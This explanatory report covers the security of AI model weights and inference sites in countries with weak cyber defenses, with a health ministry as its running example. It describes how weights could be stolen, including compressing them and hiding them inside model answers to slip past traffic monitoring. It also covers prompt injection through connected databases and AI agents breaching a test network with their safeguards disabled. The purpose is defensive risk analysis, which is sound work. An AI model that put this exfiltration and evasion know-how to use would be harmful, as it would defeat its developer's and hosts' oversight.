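# Securing AI model weights and inference infrastructure in countries with weak cyber defenses

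## What is at stake when a capable model is hosted in a country with weak cyber defenses?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine nearly everything the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run and modify the model without the developer's help. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, happens in data centers, and a growing number of these are outside the country where the developer trained the model. Governments want the hardware in their own countries so that their laws apply to it, and developers and cloud companies want the customers. In some countries that host this hardware or want to, public institutions struggle to defend their own networks.

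Suppose a health ministry in a country with weak cyber defenses wants a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, to summarize patient files and answer questions from rural clinics. National law forbids sending patient records abroad, so the ministry asks the developer to run the model inside the country. That country is then the host country, meaning the hardware that serves the model is there and its law governs the site. The operator, who runs the building, may be neither the developer nor the ministry. The developer must decide whether to put a copy of the model weights, its most valuable file, in that building, and the ministry must decide how far to depend on the model.

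### What the machines would hold

The base weights supplied by the developer are the most expensive item at stake. The research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and doesn't need the chips, data and know-how required to rebuild the model. Running a stolen model takes only computing power and the architecture, the model's structural plan, which a thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the computing cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process.

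If the ministry has the model fine-tuned on its case files, the site also stores the resulting weights. These may contain information from the files, so their theft would hurt patients as well as the developer.

Attackers can also steal prompts and outputs. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. One of its customers was the workplace software company Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the attackers reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, most of them impossible to attribute. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from its inference service. Both statements can be true, because Notion had also sent Fireworks material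 for classification jobs, and the transcripts may have been among that material. The practical lesson for a ministry is that conversations also accumulate outside the machine that answers them.

Decryption keys and access credentials take up almost no space but give access to everything else. An encrypted weight file is worth little to a thief without its key. A stolen credential lets an outsider use the model without copying it, a crime investigators call LLMjacking. Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day at some victims, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

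The last asset is evaluation data, the test questions and results that the developer and ministry use to judge whether the model is accurate and safe. Someone who has the questions can tune a model to pass them, and a list of the model's failures is a guide to attacking it. Attackers can also reach other assets through evaluation systems. In the first Fireworks intrusion, according to 杨, the attackers accessed secrets that a few customers had stored for their evaluation jobs.

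### Why a serving machine needs usable weights, and why a copy is permanent

Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but it does less while the model is running. To produce each token of an answer, the chips multiply numbers representing the request by the weights, which ordinarily must be unencrypted in memory. A ministry that wants answers at any hour therefore needs a machine that always holds usable weights. Confidential computing, meaning hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's owner during processing, shrinks the space in which the usable copy exists but does not eliminate it.

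A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has stolen them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, explains why this is true of openly released models. Websites can take a model down, but people can keep the copies they have, and the developer cannot make them install an update. Users can also train away the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Stolen weights raise the same problems, and the thief has no reputation or license to protect. If a developer finds a flaw in a model it hosts, it can fix it for every user at once, but the stolen copy keeps the flaw and all the model's abilities.

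Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a stolen model gradually loses its advantage over models anyone can download. This limits the damage from a theft somewhat, but it helps little if the thief needs the model for only a few weeks.

### Five ways to host the ministry's model

The ministry's request does not specify who would own the machines, who would enter the room or who would hold the keys. There are five common arrangements, and contracts vary a good deal within each.

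| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | Who controls the building and machines | Who controls the model and its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model abroad | Outside the country | The developer or its cloud company | The developer or its cloud company |
| A foreign cloud company's local region | Inside the country | The cloud company, under local law and often with local staff | The developer or the cloud company |
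| Rented space in a local data center | Inside the country | A local operator runs the building; the tenant owns the machines | The tenant, usually the developer or a cloud company |
| A government's own data center | Inside the country | The government | Whoever the contract names; government staff can touch the hardware either way |
| A sealed machine on the customer's premises | In the customer's building | The customer controls the room; the supplier controls the inside of the box | The developer or supplier, for as long as the seal holds |

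Remote access keeps the weights out of the country, but the ministry's credentials can still be stolen if the ministry protects them poorly. It also sends the patient files abroad, which the law forbids. Every other arrangement puts the weights within reach of people the developer did not hire. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI developers to carry out themselves, but in a rented data hall or a government data center, someone else controls entry, logs visitors and vets technicians.

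A company can also have less control than its contract suggests. Greig reports that in the second Fireworks intrusion, the attackers broke into an outside cloud provider and went from there to Fireworks' development machines. Notion's users had entrusted their text to Notion, which used Fireworks, which rented machines from a company most of them had surely never heard of.

### Theft, tampering and loss of service

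The literature focuses mostly on theft, which in this setting mainly harms the developer and the people the thief later uses the model against, who may live anywhere. The ministry's own service could continue uninterrupted, so a host government has less reason to pay for preventing theft than the developer would like.

Tampering would harm the ministry first. An intruder who can write to the serving machine could swap the weights, alter the instructions that frame each request or switch off a safeguard, and clinics would still receive fluent answers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI from state attackers, argued that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply once rival countries are nearly level and AI models do much of the research themselves, because a country set back then might never catch up. Thiergart was discussing sabotage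 of efforts to build better models, but the concern about small, gradual changes that are hard to detect also applies to a health service.

Someone can take the service down without any skill by cutting the power. The response to a theft can also interrupt service. After the Fireworks breach, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and disabled the feature that had relied on it, and Fireworks suspended self-service uploads and downloads of some datasets. Security and availability also conflict under RAND's strictest benchmark, which puts security well ahead of availability, while a ministry with clinics waiting for the service may want the reverse.

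### RAND's scales of attackers and defenses

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by skill, budget, time and access, and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | What the matching security level (SL) promises | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including untargeted mass attacks | Likely stops them | Multifactor login, access logs |
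| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Likely stops most | Weights only on servers, managed keys, guarded data centers |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Likely stops them | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Likely stops most | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
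| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Could plausibly claim to stop most | Weight storage on a fully isolated network |

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. It judges eight of them likely infeasible for attackers below OC4, the second-highest of its five levels of attacker capability.

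People now use RAND's 2024 framework in ways RAND did not plan. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on its attacker tiers to consider who might misuse an openly released model, where no theft is involved. Companies and commentators use the levels as shorthand for how safe a developer is. In 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but no published audit supports this. Much of the work needed to reach the upper levels remains to be done. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field needs most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, and RAND had called for versions of both in 2024. However, RAND researchers worked on both studies, so the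 agreement is not fully independent.

RAND's tiers have two limits for hosting abroad. They cover only the theft of weights, not tampering or loss of service, so a site could meet SL3 and still be a poor place to run a clinic's software. They are also based on what human teams could do in 2024. An OC2 attacker, for example, is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents carried out an entire intrusion into Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An attacker with OC2's time and budget can probably do more now than in 2024.

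### What "weak cyber defenses" means

RAND's levels grade a facility. The phrase "weak cyber defenses" describes a country's institutions, and it covers six things that can fail separately.

Incident response is the ability to notice an intrusion, isolate the affected machines and warn the people affected. Skilled staff means enough trained people to do this at any hour, and RAND expects qualified people to be available at all times from SL2 upward. Law and enforcement means laws against intrusion, a duty to report breaches, and police and courts that act on both. RAND's benchmarks leave this out because no company can provide it. Patching is routine but decisive. Between 2015 and 2018, the makers of the SamSam ransomware were still getting into systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. Vetting checks the people who have access, and RAND's experts largely agreed that insiders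 are a significant source of risk. Supplier control applies the same scrutiny to vendors, which is where Fireworks failed.

A country has weak cyber defenses when its public bodies lack several of these or have them only on paper. National maturity scores try to measure this. A wealthy country can still have weak defenses. RAND's list of severe breaches includes US intelligence agencies, US nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. Fireworks is also based in the US, in San Mateo.

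Weak cyber defenses are also a different problem from a hostile government. A state with excellent defenders may itself want the weights, and RAND warns that its analysis understates the danger in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. Political instability is a separate risk, since a coup can put even a well-patched data center under new control overnight. Money and training can strengthen weak institutions over some years, but they don't stop a government that intends to take the weights.

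The host country's weakness probably matters most against attackers in the middle of RAND's scale. A competent operator can keep amateurs out almost anywhere, and RAND doubted in 2024 that off-the-shelf methods could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, however good the host. Between those extremes are criminal syndicates, bribed technicians and the routine operations of foreign agencies. Against these, it matters whether local police investigate and whether anyone checked the night shift's references.

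### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of a leading model of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

The later breach of Fireworks, a company whose business is serving other people's models, is the closest thing to a confirmed weight theft on the public record. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's confirmation that the attackers had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 describes the models as unfinished weights. However, these were customers' half-trained models, and access does not prove that the intruders took working copies.

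Other cases from 2026 are even further from theft of model weights. Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026), but that kind of extraction uses a model's answers and doesn't require a copy of its weights. Prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, allegedly to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

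By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's finished, closed weights. This is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

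## How could weights be stolen from a site that only serves a model?

To steal the model in the health ministry's data center, a thief must reach a machine that holds usable weights and get them out before anyone stops the transfer. The first step is much like any other break-in. The second is unusual because frontier weights take up terabytes, and the time it takes to move them gives defenders a chance to stop the theft that they wouldn't have with a password list.

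### Five ways in

For a site like the ministry's, the attack vectors RAND lists fall into five routes: stolen credentials, software flaws, insiders, physical access and compromised suppliers. A host country with weak cyber defenses makes some of these much easier but hardly affects others.

An attacker who can log in as an administrator can steal the weights without having to break into the system. RAND notes that hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, left the consoles that manage their servers open to the internet with no password. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through a single access token that granted more access than intended. Neither mistake resulted from a country's weak cyber defenses. The host country affects this risk mainly through the people who hold accounts. If ministry staff have administrator rights on the serving machines, their weak passwords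 could expose the developer's weights. The developer can avoid most of this risk by giving the ministry accounts that can only send questions to the model.

Serving machines run much the same software everywhere, so they have much the same flaws. RAND thought in 2024 that AI software was probably more vulnerable than other kinds because the field was so young. LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January of that year, let a malicious program read what another program had left in the memory of a graphics chip (GPU), possibly including weights. How long a known flaw stays unpatched varies by country. The host's weakness matters a lot if the site has to wait for scarce local technicians to patch the machines, but barely matters if the developer's own engineers do it remotely.

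Insiders could also steal the weights, whether they hold a grudge, have been bribed or blackmailed, or were planted in the job. RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders. Background checks are only as reliable as the court and employment records they draw on, so weaknesses in the host country probably increase this risk more than any other.

An attacker with physical access doesn't need to send the weights over a network, because a few drives in a bag can hold the whole model. Physical access can also give an attacker a way into the network. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A private operator can pay for guards, locks and cameras almost anywhere, but private guards can't hold off soldiers and may not be willing to turn away a policeman who has no warrant.

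Some supplier risks exist in any country, while others depend on local firms. Attackers once slipped a malicious component into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models, and it collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. That kind of attack can reach a site anywhere. The firms that maintain the power, cabling and cooling are local, and from SL3 upward RAND wants operators to monitor all of them, including those that service the air conditioners. Where only one or two firms can do the work, the operator may have little choice about which to hire.

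A developer that runs its own software and limits the ministry's accounts can therefore offset much of the country's weakness against remote attackers, but it can do less to stop people in the building from stealing the weights.

### Why a serving site is more exposed than a training site

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) compares how weights are held during training and after it. During training, the weights change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters of fairly uniform hardware. Once the model is finished, the developer copies the weights to many places and onto mixed hardware, much of it rented. On rented hardware, the developer controls its own software, but someone else owns the servers, cabling and network switches, and other customers may share them.

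According to Jain and colleagues, an outsider could reach weights in use from another machine on the same network (such as a server rented by a different customer), from a different customer's GPU on the same high-speed links, or through physical contact with the hardware. They cite an earlier attack, Hermes, in which researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server and its GPU.

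In all three positions, the attacker sees raw bytes with no labels showing which number belongs where. The attacker can still infer the model's structure, because standard serving software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order (Jain and colleagues built software that scrambles the layout). The weights also stay the same while the model is in service, so an attacker can combine fragments captured weeks apart, whereas fragments of a model in training would come from different versions.

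The number of sites also matters, because every site holds a copy of the same weights and a thief needs only one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each site had a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen, independently of the others. A developer with 20 sites would then have a 33% chance of at least one theft within a year. This added risk gives a developer a reason to hesitate before expanding to another country, even when the site there looks reasonably secure.

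Jain and colleagues were presenting a defense for serving machines, so they had reason to stress the danger, and the attacks they cite are research demonstrations. Training sites have risks too. RAND mentions leftover checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of a model, and copies that a researcher meant to delete. However, a developer can clean up its own training site, but not a data hall that belongs to someone else.

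### How long copying takes

Once a thief has reached the weights, a simple formula gives the time needed to send them out over the network:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × unnoticed outbound rate)

A thief who sends out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed would need 100 days to steal 1 terabyte of weights, or 10 days after compressing them tenfold. Ten gigabytes a day is just under one megabit per second, which is very little traffic for a data center.

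How fast a thief can copy weights out unnoticed depends on how alert the site's security staff are. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of a simulated attack that it ran on two American organizations at once, a government services body and a water operator. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organization took infected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded because the real alarms were lost among thousands of false ones, and CISA's team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed. The team eventually took over the Windows networks of both organizations, so fast detection didn't prevent a break-in. But a thief who needs 100 days undetected would much prefer the second organization. Since both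 were in the same country, it is risky to infer a site's alertness from its location.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must stay fast and usable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a thief has no such constraint. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

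In this threat model, the attacker has already broken into a serving machine and can read unencrypted weights, but can't enter the site to copy them onto a drive. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data inside the model's ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls. How fast the weights can be stolen depends on how much data each account receives, how many accounts the attacker has, and what share of an answer can carry hidden data.

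Brown and colleagues tested the compression on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They replaced groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical patterns, then retrained the compressed models. They measured how much accuracy the models lost using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

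| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The smaller model performed almost as well after 14-fold compression, while the larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion by Brown and colleagues that larger models may be easier to compress. However, they gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training (50 million tokens against 1 billion), which may account for some or all of the difference.

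The study's headline range, 16-fold to 100-fold, needs more caution. The upper end is based on Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta. Brown and colleagues could reproduce its weights closely at 160-fold compression, but they didn't test whether the reproduced model still worked, nor did they compress a frontier-size model. Tenfold seems a sensible figure for a defender to plan around, since a determined thief could spend far more on repair than the researchers did.

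Brown and colleagues based their time estimates on a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, that could be compressed 32-fold. They assumed the attacker had up to 200,000 accounts on a service with 100 million daily users and could use up to a tenth of each answer for hidden data. At those upper limits, their inputs give the following times.

| What each account receives per day | Hidden data per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
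|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output a service sends affects how quickly weights can be stolen even more than compression does. Stealing them through a text-only service is slow, but a video service hardly hinders an attacker.

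Detection matters just as much. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, so detection would take almost three years on average. Under that assumption, the thief at the text-only service would succeed about 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, the same thief would almost certainly fail even with compression. RAND says that most advanced intruders, such as state hacking groups, go undiscovered for years, which is consistent with the low 0.1% figure. However, the estimates don't account for the heavy computation needed to compress a huge file on someone else's machines, which a watchful operator might spot.

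Hiding stolen weights in the model's answers would be much harder at the ministry's site than at a service with 100 million users. Suppose 5,000 health workers each receive ten pages of text a day. Their answers add up to about 150 megabytes, and a thief who could hide data in a tenth of that would move 15 megabytes a day. Copying the 3.6-terabyte model would take about 20 years, even with 32-fold compression. This estimate holds only if an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the network in a given time, stops the machines from sending more than the answers require. Without that limit, the thief could send the weights out directly.

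Brown and colleagues also tried three defenses that work on the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger. Another defense periodically rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a mathematical way to undo much of the rearrangement, though rebuilding a whole model that way looked much harder than rebuilding one layer.

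They preferred the third defense, a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights that encode where and when a copy was in use. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second. The mark survived a modest amount of further training, but nobody tried to remove it on purpose. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but a developer with copies in a dozen countries could use it to identify which site a stolen model came from.

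### AI lowers the skill an attacker needs

Breaking into a well-built network used to take a team of experts, and few experts would have spent weeks attacking a provincial health service. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is evidence that this is changing. The institute had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The network's builders followed many good security practices and, unlike in earlier tests, did not deliberately leave a way in.

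The models started on a machine that was connected to the network, but they had no login for it. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems, and they had no instructions on how to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

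The test conditions favored the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and that no person or AI system was responding to alarms, although automated protection was running on the machines. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. But the institute thought the models could do even better with a bigger budget or a human guiding them.

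This list offers some reassurance to a well-staffed site but not to a thinly staffed one, because nobody responded to the alarms at one of the two organizations in CISA's exercise either. The low cost is also a concern, since RAND's OC2 attacker, with a budget of $10,000, could pay for nearly 60 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

That attacker would still need a model without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't sell. But whoever steals a model's weights can train its safeguards away, and could then use the model to break into another site. If open models stay as close behind closed ones as Bengio and colleagues estimate, anyone may be able to download a similarly capable model during 2027.

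Other tests point to limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model also scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters especially for weight theft because a thief who gained control of the systems would still have to stay hidden until the weights were copied. The UK test ended before that stage, when the model gained control of the research systems. AI has made breaking in much easier, but there is less evidence so far that it has made staying hidden afterward any easier.

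### Distillation needs no break-in

Someone who wants a model's abilities can also pay for its answers and train a new model on them. This technique, called distillation, requires accounts, money and computing power but no access to the site. It is legitimate when the model's owner permits it. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

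The companies allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that remove user information. They also used a gray market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, to get around geographic restrictions. When a developer blocked one path, their systems automatically switched to another. NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it saved them much time and money.

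The Chinese government's role is less clear. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies wrote only of likely government "awareness", not direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment. Some of the dates are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 itself to early 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain this, but it is a reason to avoid relying too much on the details.

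Distillation usually yields a worse copy than theft does. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically fall well short of the originals, and an outsider can't distill a model that the developer hasn't released. Someone who steals the weights has the original model immediately. Still, distillation limits what a developer gains by spending on physical and network security. If a rival can make a fair imitation by paying for ordinary access to the model, even perfect protection of the weights preserves only the original's advantage over the imitation.

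The defenses are also quite different. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers watch for unusual accounts and usage, share intelligence with cloud companies and resellers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to altering answers because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse ones and have no way to know. That objection is serious for the ministry, since a clinic could act on an altered answer.

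Local hosting may make distillation harder to catch. A developer that serves everyone from its own machines can compare usage patterns across millions of accounts. If the ministry's records have to stay in the country, the developer may never see that somebody is using a nurse's account to ask thousands of questions a night.

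## How do weaknesses in government security reach a hosted model, and what do past breaches show?

The nurse's account belongs to the ministry, so it is only as safe as the ministry's network. A hosted model also depends on the state for policing and the patient records it reads, often for power, and sometimes for its building. A break-in or failure in any of these can affect even a model that the developer has secured well. Only some of these connections lead to the weights, so most of the damage would be to the service and patients' data.

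### From a weak institution to the model

Every hosting arrangement, even remote access to a model abroad, involves government accounts. Staff log in through the ministry's directory, the system that records who works there and what each person may do. An intruder who controls the directory can log in as any doctor and read whatever that doctor can read. If the same directory also determines who administers the serving machines, the intruder can become an administrator and reach the weights.

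Attackers can also influence the model through the systems connected to it. The model has to fetch patient files from the ministry's database before it can summarize them. Someone who can write to that database can plant false entries, or text phrased so that the model treats it as an instruction (a technique called prompt injection), without access to the machines that run the model.

A shared state data center makes the weights much easier for an intruder to reach. Agencies in one building tend to share network equipment, administrators and backup systems to save money, so an intruder who enters through the tax office's neglected web server may be able to move to the health ministry's machines. The developer can harden its own racks but has no say over how the agencies secure their systems.

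Problems with local telecoms and power mostly affect availability. A broken cable or an attacker who breaks into the carrier can cut the clinics off, but neither exposes properly encrypted traffic. An outage can also endanger the weights indirectly, because a developer monitoring the site from abroad sees nothing while the line is down, and someone inside the building could use that time to steal them.

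Slow incident response gives an intruder more time to copy the weights. If the operator's staff notice an intruder using a doctor's account, they can block the account within minutes, but only the ministry can find out how the intruder got the password and which other passwords were stolen.

Weak policing matters most for insiders. A private operator can vet technicians and fire a dishonest one, but it can't search anyone's home or prosecute anyone. Fulcrum's *Indonesia’s National Data Centre Ransomware Attack*, an analysis of a 2024 breach, describes penalties for cybercrime of six years in prison and a fine of about $37,000. Fulcrum points out that how well these penalties deter people depends heavily on whether the police can detect and investigate the crime.

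### A cloud region that shares little with the state

A foreign cloud company could fairly answer that most of these weaknesses don't affect its data centers. In a well-designed local region, the company owns the machines, runs its own network between sites, patches its own software, staffs its own security desk and keeps its own list of administrators, many of whom work abroad. The government is a customer whose accounts can only send questions to the model. An intruder who has taken over the tax authority's servers is then no closer to the weights than anyone else on the internet.

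This argument is largely right, and it is the main reason not to use a country's record of government breaches to predict breaches in every building there. But it completely rules out only one of the channels.

| Channel | What it mainly exposes | In a foreign-run region |
|---|---|---|
| Government accounts and connected systems | Prompts, answers and patient files; the weights too if government accounts have administrator rights | Remains, but should not lead to the weights |
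| Shared state data center | Everything on the site | Disappears |
| Local telecoms and power | Availability, and the developer's remote view of the site | Remains, though generators and a second carrier help |
| Slow incident response | More time for an intruder | Remains for the ministry's part of the system |
| Weak policing of insiders | The weights, on a drive | Remains for anyone who works in the building |

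Even if a company runs the site with its own staff and every engineer is foreign, the guards, electricians and cooling technicians probably live nearby, and so do their families. Attackers can bribe or threaten them however secure the company's network is.

Separation from government networks can also weaken after the model is deployed. A ministry that wants control over its model may ask for a private network link, single sign-on through its own directory, or administrator rights for its own technicians. These requests are reasonable for a customer that wants a sovereign deployment, but each one reconnects the model to the state's networks. A developer that relies on separation therefore has to keep checking for new connections.

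### Costa Rica, 2022

On April 17, 2022, Conti, a criminal group reportedly based in Russia, attacked the servers of Costa Rica's Finance Ministry with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The attack disabled the online tax system and the customs system, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia. Two days later someone defaced the science and technology ministry's website, and within hours Conti was stealing email from the National Meteorological Institute. In all, attackers targeted 27 public institutions.

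CCDCOE does not identify the entry point or establish how the attack spread. The attackers may have moved between institutions through shared connections or broken into each one separately. Only movement through shared connections would be direct evidence that a weak agency endangers its neighbors. Separate break-ins would suggest that many agencies had similar flaws, which would also be a risk for a model that depends on several of them.

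Conti demanded $20 million and threatened to publish what it had taken, including citizens' tax returns. Its leak site listed about 672 gigabytes of data. The 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' estimates would shrink to 360 gigabytes with tenfold compression. Conti therefore moved nearly twice that much data out of government networks. This does not show whether Conti could have reached a serving machine, but it suggests that file size alone would not have protected a model on a similarly monitored network.

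The second wave is closer to the ministry's situation. On May 31, Hive, another criminal group, attacked the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs public health care. The fund had to shut down all its critical systems, including the national digital health record, and health officials could not open medical records. If the fund had been using a hosted model to summarize patient files, the model would have had no files to work from, even if it was running normally in a separate building. The attack came more than three weeks after the president declared a national emergency on May 8, so even a government already on alert could not protect its health service in time.

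The government refused to pay either group, and the effects lasted until the end of June. The country's foreign trade chamber estimated losses of about $125 million in the first 48 hours, more than six times Conti's ransom demand. That figure is rough because the chamber published it on April 19, when the 48 hours had barely ended. The government also had to arrange advance payments for 3,160 teachers who had missed their pay.

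Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain helped with the recovery. A country that relies on outside help can recover, but it has to choose which systems to restore first. It would probably restore tax, customs and payroll systems before a health ministry's AI model, so clinics need a way to work without the model for weeks.

### Indonesia, 2024

The Indonesian attack is the clearest example of what can happen when many agencies depend on one state facility. On June 20, 2024, Brain Cipher ransomware struck the Temporary National Data Center in Surabaya. Fulcrum counts 282 disrupted public services, including immigration, airport services and online student registration, while other sources count 210 affected agencies. By either count, one attack on one site stopped a large part of the national government's online work. Major services were down for four to seven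 days, and some for longer.

The attack affected the immigration directorate, which holds travel histories and data on tourists, but not the Home Affairs Ministry's civil registry, which holds data on foreigners with residence permits. Both sets of records belonged to the same government, under the same laws and national cyber agency. An agency's exposure depended on what it shared with the data center in Surabaya, which is good evidence for the cloud company's argument about separation.

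Missing backups made the damage much worse. The government said about 98% of the data at one site had no backup, and Fulcrum reports that several ministries and agencies lacked even basic copies. The attackers demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay, then released the decryption key for free on July 3. Until then, recovery had depended on emergency measures and on whether the attackers would release the key.

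If a hosted model is lost, the base weights are easy to replace because the developer has other copies, but the fine-tuned weights are harder. If they may contain patient information, the law that keeps patient files in the country probably covers them too, so the developer can't hold a backup abroad. The ministry would then need to keep one at a second site inside the country, on a different network with different administrators. Otherwise an attack like the one in Surabaya could destroy the only copy of months of work, along with the test results that showed the model was safe to use.

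The response was slow and confused. The communications ministry, the national cyber agency and Telkom, the state telecoms company, blamed each other. A director general lost his job, but the minister kept his. A contract for a hosted model involves at least the developer, the operator and the ministry. If it doesn't specify who can order a disconnection and who pays for recovery, the parties may also blame each other while the system is down.

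### Albania, 2021–2022

Criminals usually reveal their attacks so that they can demand a ransom, whereas a foreign state stealing weights would want to stay hidden. The attack on Albania's government is a useful example because the intruders first hid and later revealed themselves, and because US investigators published a timeline. FBI and CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) attributes the attack to Iranian state hackers who called themselves HomeLand Justice.

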